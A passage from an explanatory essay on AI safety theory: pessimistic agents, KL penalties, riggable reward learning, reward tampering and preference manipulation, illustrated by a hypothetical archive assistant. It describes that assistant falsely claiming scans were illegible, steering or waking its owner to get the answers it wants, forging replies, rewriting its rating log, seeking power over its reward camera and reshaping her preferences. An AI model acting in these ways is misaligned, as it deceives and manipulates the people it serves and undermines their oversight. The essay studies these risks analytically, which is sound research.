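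The proven guarantee is much weaker than the simulation's results. It bounds the sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities, and with the simulation's settings and equal starting weights that bound is about 10^50. A second theorem shows that an event that is very unlikely under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the imitator. With the same settings, it gives a nontrivial limit only if the demonstrator's chance of causing the event is below about $e^{-6\times10^{19}}$. For something the demonstrator would never do, the limit is zero, so the theorem is most useful for absolute prohibitions. It also requires the true demonstrator to be among the models, which Cohen and colleagues consider unrealistic in many settings.

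### Staying close to a human policy

Companies that train language models usually combine imitation with reward. They first train a base model to predict human text, then train it to earn reward, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The usual penalty is the *KL divergence*,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a\pi(a)\log_2\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)},$$

where π is the agent's policy and β now stands for the base policy. If the base policy were the owner herself, any action she would never take would carry an infinite penalty.

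*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the base policy is only a learned imitation of a trusted person. Suppose the owner never purges letters, but an imitator with limited evidence assigns purging a 1 per cent probability. An agent that purges them 1 per cent of the time incurs no penalty for diverging from the imitator, and one that always purges them incurs a penalty of only 6.6 bits.

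The gap widens in unfamiliar situations. After an event that has never happened before, the imitator still assigns some probability to the hypothesis that the owner would now do whatever maximises the reward. If that probability is one in a billion, an agent that acts on the hypothesis incurs a total penalty of at most 30 bits over the rest of its life, so a limit averaging 0.003 bits per decision over 10,000 decisions wouldn't stop it. Cohen and colleagues prove that such a policy always exists, and that its penalty is small when the reward and the new event are both simple to describe.

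More training data hardly helps. As data accumulates, the simplest new event still to come gets more complex, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Golden Handcuffs and the KL penalty both depend on hypotheses that no past evidence can exclude. The pessimist stops because disaster might follow a new event, whereas the KL-limited agent can continue because the owner might do anything after one. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that the base policy be the imitator that asks when unsure, and they change the principle to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". This base policy gives no probability to an action that at least one plausible model of the owner rules out, so the penalty for taking that action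 is infinite.

Nobody can yet implement that remedy, because the imitator it needs is intractable. There is some experimental evidence for the problem. Cohen and colleagues trained an agent with a KL penalty relative to Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model, and found that the agent exploited the base model's tendency to keep some probability on simple behaviour. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and note that the experiment doesn't test whether policies close to the maximum reward are simple, which the theory also requires.

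### What this gives a value learner

Pessimistic agents maximise a given reward while avoiding unfamiliar situations. This can limit the damage if the reward is wrong, but the agents don't try to learn the correct reward.

Suppose the designers reward the archive assistant for free disk space, while the owner cares about completeness. A Golden Handcuffs assistant with a large enough L lets her decide whether to purge letters for the first time. She decides against it, so the letters survive. But the assistant hasn't learned that she values them. It still aims for free space, and it leaves the letters alone because purging them would be new.

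An assistant pursuing the wrong reward can also do harm through familiar actions. If the owner sometimes deletes blurred photographs, the assistant has plenty of precedent for doing the same, and may delete thousands that she would have kept. No single deletion is a simple new event. A rule such as "the thousandth blurred photograph deleted in a week" might catch the pattern, but only if L is large enough to include it.

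We could apply Cohen and Hutter's rule to preference hypotheses instead of worlds, so that the assistant serves the owner as well as it can under the worst plausible account of what she wants. With a β of 0.95, it keeps a folder when the space hypothesis has a probability of 0.70 or 0.90. Once that probability passes 0.95, the rule stops considering the completeness hypothesis and the assistant purges the folder, with almost a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. A higher β would protect the letters for longer, but the owner would wait longer for her disk space. The rule doesn't supply a missing hypothesis, such as privacy, or correct a bad likelihood.

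Pessimism may be more useful as a restraint on a learner than as a way to learn. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, an essay on this family of models, is sceptical of aiming directly at a system with the right values. It favours a system that does limited damage while it keeps asking what its goals should be. Such an assistant would use the owner's answers to revise its reward, and its pessimism about unfamiliar situations to keep the letters intact until she answered.

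### Do trained systems behave like AIXI?

The theorems about Golden Handcuffs and KL penalties concern ideal learners that consider every computable possibility. They bear on real AI systems only if trained networks resemble these learners, and researchers disagree about whether they do.

AIXI Labs, a safety organisation whose work draws heavily on Cohen's, believes that agents trained by continual reinforcement learning over long horizons "converge towards some version of AIXI" as they become more powerful. Its founders argue that textbook reinforcement learning assumes there are no traps, whereas AIXI is general enough to include them. They admit that the convergence claim needs more rigour. Among other things, they don't know how limited computing power changes a system's preference for simple explanations, or how to model an agent that reasons about itself.

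One commenter on their announcement accepts that somebody could define a series of agents that approaches AIXI, but sees little reason to think that real training produces one. AIXI aims to maximise reward, whereas developers use reward as a signal to produce the behaviour they want. They have settled on pretraining followed by short, separately scored tasks partly because the signal works well there. The commenter concludes that the real problem resembles an assistance game, and would like to see a series of agents that get steadily better at such games until one starts to ignore what the human is trying to convey.

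This objection matters for value learning, because a system that treats reward as evidence of what someone wants is closer to a value learner than to AIXI. On the other side, *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* criticizes assistance games for taking the human and the machine as given, which hides the question of what it means to serve a person who reaches the machine only through a terminal. The essay also argues that AIXI resembles current systems in some respects, because pretrained networks are close to black-box predictors and developers then train them on rewards.

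The similarity is weaker for planning. The essay concedes that reinforcement learning produces a policy without exposing an explicit plan. This is a difficulty for Golden Handcuffs, which needs the predicted value of the agent's best plan to determine when to hand over control.

Another commenter objects that AIXI is "blind to inner alignment". AIXI pursues its given reward by definition, while a trained system may pursue something else that happened to earn reward in training. Adding −L to the reward scale might not make such a system cautious. The essay's author replies that systems trained on reward across a very wide range of tasks have a strong incentive to pursue reward itself, and asks why a change of date would overturn such a system's goals but not its abilities. The author is unsure of this answer, and describes several ways in which a system might stop caring about reward as it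 became more capable. A further commenter suggests using AIXI as a baseline and asking when and how far trained agents resemble it.

The author also accepts that statements about AIXI will hold for real systems only asymptotically, at best. The results worth transferring are therefore those that still hold when the constants are wrong, a standard that suits controlling an AI better than teaching it values. The Golden Handcuffs theorem only partly meets that standard. Its constant *C* is in an exponent, so a designer who underestimates it by ten bits needs an L about 1,000 times larger than planned, and nobody knows what *C* would be for a neural network. A designer could still borrow the idea, but would have to find a workable L by experiment, using events that the system did not encounter in training.

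## When the agent can influence the evidence about values

A pessimistic assistant stops at the letters and asks the owner what to do with them, but her answer may depend on how the assistant words the question. She will probably say yes to "May I remove 40 redundant scans?" and no to "May I permanently delete your father's letters?", even if both questions are about the same folder. If the assistant scores higher after a yes, it has a reason to choose the first wording.

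The earlier bounds mostly treat the human's feedback as information about a fixed fact. Hutter's predictor can't affect the sequence it predicts, and Amin and colleagues keep the hidden reward the same in every task. Kosoy allows for corrupt answers, but relies on the mentor to avoid them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) makes a similar assumption. It studies a human and an assistant who play the same game over many rounds, and uses regret to measure how well they do together. The human's preferences may differ from round to round, but the whole sequence has to be fixed before the game begins. The paper also proves fundamental limits on learning optimal assistance in the adaptive setting, where the preferences don't have to be fixed in advance.

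### Two ways to score the same feedback

In his Arbital essay on online guarantees, Christiano describes a game in which the agent receives an input *x*, gives an output *y* and then learns a function *f* that scores every output it could have given. The agent's payoff is *f*(*x*, *y*). In the archive, *f* could be a scorecard on which the owner rates each option for the evening's folder, including those the assistant didn't take.

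The assistant's choice may change what she writes on the card. Suppose the assistant can keep the folder, purge it, or purge it and claim in a note that the scans were illegible.

| What the assistant does | Her score for keeping | Her score for purging | Her score for purging with a note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps, or purges without a note | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Purges with a note | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

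Christiano points out that an online guarantee for this game can be read in two ways. On the first reading, the scorecards are a fixed sequence, and the agent has to do almost as well on them as the best strategy in the comparison class. The note then adds nothing, because purging scores the same with or without it on either card. On the second reading, the fixed sequence consists of mappings from actions to scorecards, so the agent has to do almost as well as the best strategy when each action is scored on the card it would have produced. Keeping then scores 0.8, purging 0.2, and purging with a note 0.9.

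An assistant that always keeps has no regret on the first reading, because 0.8 is the best score on every card it received. On the second reading, its regret is 0.1 points per folder, or 1,000 points over 10,000 folders, because deceiving her would have scored higher.

Christiano says that guarantees of the first kind are typically easier to obtain and seem more useful for controlling AI. The first reading takes her scorecards as given, just as some definitions of regret take the agent's current state as given. Ignoring how the agent reached its state was a weakness when it could fall into a trap, but ignoring how the scorecards came about removes the reward for steering her answer. However, it doesn't penalise an assistant that steers her answer anyway. An assistant that leaves the note every evening also has no regret on the first reading, since it gets the best score on the cards it received.

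### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. It defines a *learning process* as a rule that assigns each reward function *R* a probability *P*(*R* | *h*), given a complete history *h* of actions and observations. Dewey's rule for weighting utility functions is an example, and the agent maximises expected value as Dewey's does. The agent's policy affects the history, which determines which reward function it ends up with. The agent can therefore raise its expected value either by doing well under the right reward function or by making one that is easy to satisfy more likely.

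A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment μ determine the reward function, and the history is only evidence about which environment the agent is in:

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

A learning process is *unriggable* if the reward function the agent expects to learn, averaged over all possible outcomes, is the same whatever policy it follows, and *riggable* otherwise.

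Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because an agent that uses Bayes' rule can't expect new evidence to push its beliefs in a particular direction. For example, the archive assistant started with a probability of 0.70 that the owner wants space. If it watches whether she bins a duplicate, there is a 62 per cent chance that she does, which raises the probability to 0.90, and a 38 per cent chance that she doesn't, which lowers it to 0.37. The expected probability is still 0.70, so the assistant's only reason to look is to learn what she wants.

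An unriggable learning process need not be uninfluenceable, but Armstrong and colleagues prove that each one has an uninfluenceable counterpart, defined over a large enough set of environments, that leads to the same expected reward function after every complete history. The same behaviour is therefore optimal under both. But the counterpart's reward functions can be peculiar, so the theorem doesn't show that an agent with an unriggable process learns anything sensible.

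### A child chooses a career

The running example is a child who asks one parent what career to pursue and treats the answer as final. The banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1, because rewards are easier to get as a banker. The child's beliefs about the parents determine what kind of learning process this is.

| What the child believes | Kind of process | What asking does |
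|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with even odds on either career | Uninfluenceable | Reveals something that was already settled |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Gives even odds on either career, though the choice of parent may decide which |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | Lets the child pick a career by picking a parent |

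In the riggable case, the child asks the mother and gets 10 instead of 1. Suppose asking her now carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. But asking the father would score higher under both functions, with 10 instead of 9 under the banker function and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor function. Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this, while every riggable process leads to it under some relabelling of the reward functions.

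The archive assistant can do the same by choosing when to ask. At noon the owner would say to keep everything, and the assistant could earn 8 for the folder. At three in the morning she would agree to a purge, and it could earn 10. If its rule treats both answers as equally good evidence, it will wake her, even if waking her loses a point under both hypotheses. Adding 100 points to both completeness scores would now make it wait until noon, since it would earn 108 by waiting and only 9 by waking her.

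An unriggable process can still go badly wrong if the agent can influence it. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded if the other colour wins. The two rewards are still equally likely, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose the swap, because losing is much easier than winning.

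### Asking too much and too little

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid. Money is one step north of the start, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each move reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The mother's answer counts as correct. They compared a standard agent with a repaired one that aims for whatever the mother would say, whether or not it has asked her.

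| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate of its reward | Its true reward | The repaired agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (the agent knows this) | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" (the agent knows this) | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

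In the first row, the agent makes a trip to hear an answer it could already predict, because its rule counts only answers it has received. In the second row, it avoids both parents because it knows what they would say. Until it asks, its rule gives each career a probability of one half, so the money seems worth half of 10. An archive assistant with this flaw might never ask about the letters because it knew the answer would be no.

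### The repair and what it requires

The fix is to define the correct reward by what the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues use the example of an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in the envelope in an hour can write its own. If it is told instead to maximise the reward that someone would have written if the agent had never been switched on, it gains nothing by forging a message, because the forgery isn't evidence of what that person would have written.

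For the archive, the default could be to ask the owner at noon, in plain words and without a misleading note. The assistant may still talk to her at three in the morning, but what she says then counts only as evidence about her answer at noon.

This method makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but the designers have to choose the default, and a bad default gives a bad definition of what the owner wants. In the grid, the mother's answer was correct only because the experimenters had decided it was. The agent may also have to estimate an answer that nobody ever gives. For example, if the assistant has already told the owner that her scans are illegible, it can no longer observe what she would have said without the note.

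Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. The designers therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This is awkward for value learning, which is appealing because the owner doesn't have to specify everything beforehand. The researchers suggest looking for processes that are almost unriggable but easier to change, which seems more practical for an assistant whose owner will keep finding mistakes in its rules.

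They also liken riggability to an incentive to tamper with feedback. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues examine when a reinforcement learner has an incentive to tamper with the process that produces its reward in *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*.

### Why an advanced agent might seize its own reward

In 2022 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that sufficiently advanced agents would intervene in how they receive reward. Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. To avoid the difficulty of judging how good the world is, he imagines a magic box that displays the answer as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward.

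Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Its reward may equal the number on the box, which Cohen calls the *distal* model, or the number that the camera sees, which he calls the *proximal* model. The argument then needs these assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from. Cohen thinks it needs this skill for difficult tasks in unfamiliar settings.
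2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it tests its hypotheses when the answer is worth more than the test.
3. It doesn't consider the distal model far more plausible from the start.
4. It can test the two models cheaply, for example by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera.
5. It is possible for an agent to gain enough power to secure its reward against almost any interference.
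6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a contest for that power.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent puts up the paper, receives the number written on it and discards the distal model. From then on it tries to control what the camera sees. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, by Cohen and Hutter in The Conversation, explains that the agent would then compete with people for all available energy, because more energy can always reduce the chance that something damages the camera. The agent would pursue even a drop in that chance from one in a million to one in ten million.

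The third assumption matters a great deal. Suppose the archive's owner rates the assistant every evening and a log file stores the rating. Serving her well earns 0.8 a day, and if only the log matters, controlling it would earn 1 a day. The assistant can test this by changing a bad rating to 1, and at worst it loses one day's reward. If both hypotheses are equally likely, the test gains an average of 0.1 a day, which makes up for the lost reward in eight days. If the log hypothesis starts at one in a billion, making up the loss takes about 11 million years, so the assistant has no reason to run the test.

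Cohen accepts that the third assumption fails for some agents. For a chess program, "winning is rewarded" is much simpler than an explanation involving a computer on Earth that somebody could interfere with. But an agent that works with computers and cameras already has to model them, so the second explanation adds little complexity. The interviewers suggested covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent could adopt the rule "what the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button that cancels the reward". That rule is slightly more complex, and he wants researchers to find out whether enough such exceptions could make the proximal model too implausible to test.

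The second assumption doesn't have to hold either. Cohen has designed an agent that violates it, though he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

### Does the argument reach assistance games?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne also apply the argument to assistance games. The machine receives no reward in these games, but it still learns about the human through hardware. The archive assistant might therefore be uncertain whether it should serve the preferences of the person who writes the replies or those expressed in whatever replies reach its inbox. If the second were right, it could write its own replies and choose preferences that are easy to satisfy.

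The commenter on the AIXI Labs announcement who wanted to model the problem as an assistance game objects that this extension assumes the human sends an extremely crude signal, which is odd when the machine's ability to learn is at its theoretical limit. The commenter also objects that the extension ranks the machine's hypotheses about utility by a rough analogy with AIXI, although AIXI doesn't solve assistance games. The commenter adds that people know they perceive others only through their own senses, and still learn what others want. No one had replied to these objections in the thread by September 2026.

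The second objection seems particularly strong, because an agent in an assistance game can't run the decisive experiment. When the reward-seeking agent puts up its piece of paper, it learns from the reward which model was right. If the archive assistant forges a reply, nothing it observes afterwards reveals whether forged replies count. It has to rely on its starting probabilities, so the argument depends on how the assistant ranks its hypotheses.

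Suppose honest service is worth 0.8 under both hypotheses, while forging replies is worth 1 if the inbox is what matters and 0 if the owner is. The assistant then forges replies only if it gives the inbox hypothesis a probability above 80 per cent. But if forged replies could express a preference worth 10, the threshold would fall to 8 per cent. The extension could therefore still apply to an assistant that cannot sensibly put its hypotheses on one scale. A richer signal from the owner wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since it would also arrive through hardware, but it might help the assistant recognise that its messages come from a person with a life outside the inbox.

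Assistance games can also allow the assistant to interfere with what the human sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, 2024) uses an experimental model to analyse the trade-offs the assistant faces when deciding whether to do so.

### When she really changes her mind

The assistant can also change what the owner wants. Suppose it sends her articles about the benefits of an empty house, and after a month she no longer cares about the letters. When she then says "purge them", she is reporting her preferences accurately, and the assistant hasn't forged or misread anything.

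*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting the person's reward function change along with the world. The symbol θ stands for everything about a person that affects her judgments, including her beliefs and emotions, and the agent's actions can change it. The paper calls a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every θ she could come to have.

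In the paper's main example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the first exposure and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later exposure at +100. If each exposure is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, the total becomes positive at the third step and reaches 800 after ten steps. The original Bob would score the same ten steps at −1,000.

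Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for settings where a person can have one of two reward functions and a change from one to the other is permanent. An agent that maximises reward as the person experiences it will bring about the change if it plans far enough ahead and the average reward available after the change is higher than the best average without it.

We can apply this to an owner who values completeness. Keeping a folder is worth 8 points to her, and purging one would be worth 10 if she came to want space. Suppose the assistant can change her mind in the time it takes to handle five folders, scoring nothing meanwhile. Changing her mind and then purging scores higher than keeping everything if there are more than 25 folders. With 10,000 folders, it scores 99,950 by the preferences she holds when each folder is handled, compared with 80,000 for keeping everything. By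 her original preferences, the same plan scores −199,900.

These totals depend on the same uncertain scale as before. If purging were worth 5 instead of 10, the campaign would never be worthwhile.

A shorter planning horizon would remove this incentive, because an assistant that looks only 20 folders ahead can't recover what it loses during the campaign. But Carroll and colleagues show that short horizons create other incentives. A system that plans one step ahead will show people clickbait because it ignores the trust it will lose later.

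### Which version of her does the guarantee protect?

Calculating regret requires scoring both totals by someone's preferences. In the archive example, an assistant that never tries to change the owner's mind has no regret by her original preferences, but at least 19,950 if each folder is scored as she would judge it at the time. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgment should count.

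| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | Often rewards turning her into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | Ignores all her earlier objections, so manipulation can pay even in one step |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Can lock in her old preferences and make her later self unhappy |
| Natural shifts | What hers would have been at each moment without the agent | Gives up on helping her improve on that course, and can still lead to unwanted influence |
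| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, but the agent must not alter how her preferences develop | May allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, looking one step ahead | Makes the agent less capable and doesn't remove every incentive to influence her |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers consider correct | Requires someone to choose it, and pursuing it can still lead her away from it |
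| ParetoUD | Every version she could become, each of which must do at least as well as if the agent did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only policy that qualifies |

Carroll and colleagues liken the usual way of training language models on human ratings to the final-reward objective, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have swayed them. They see flattery by chatbots as consistent with the influence they would expect from this objective, though it doesn't prove that the objective caused the flattery.

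An assistant that protects its owner's initial preferences may serve her badly, because she may have good reasons to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, an outcome worth −10 per step under his new preferences. Retraining the assistant from time to time may not help, because someone whose preferences it has locked in may ask for more of the same.

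The natural-shifts objective resembles the envelope repair because both refer to what would have happened without the agent. If the owner would have kept her clutter forever without help, an assistant with this objective can't count her learning to enjoy a tidy archive as a success.

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight, and the archive example shows how restrictive it is. Suppose doing nothing keeps the folder, which is worth 2 to an owner who wants space and 8 to one who wants completeness. Purging fails the test because the second owner would score it at −20. Moving the duplicates to a slow external drive, worth 9 to the first owner and 7 to the second, also fails because it would leave the second owner one point worse off than doing nothing. The assistant has to leave the folder alone, although most people would think a gain of 7 was worth a loss of 1.

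Carroll and colleagues assume that the designers already know every reward function a person could have and how each one changes. More data about that person therefore wouldn't settle which of those reward functions should count. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of what is optimal.

The model also has no built-in way to distinguish good influence from bad. Reading her father's letters might lead an owner who wants space to want completeness instead, while a month of articles might do the opposite, and the model could describe both changes in the same way. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score changes in preferences, so that she could welcome the first change and object to the second. The designers would still have to decide what to do if she came to welcome the second change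 after reading the articles.
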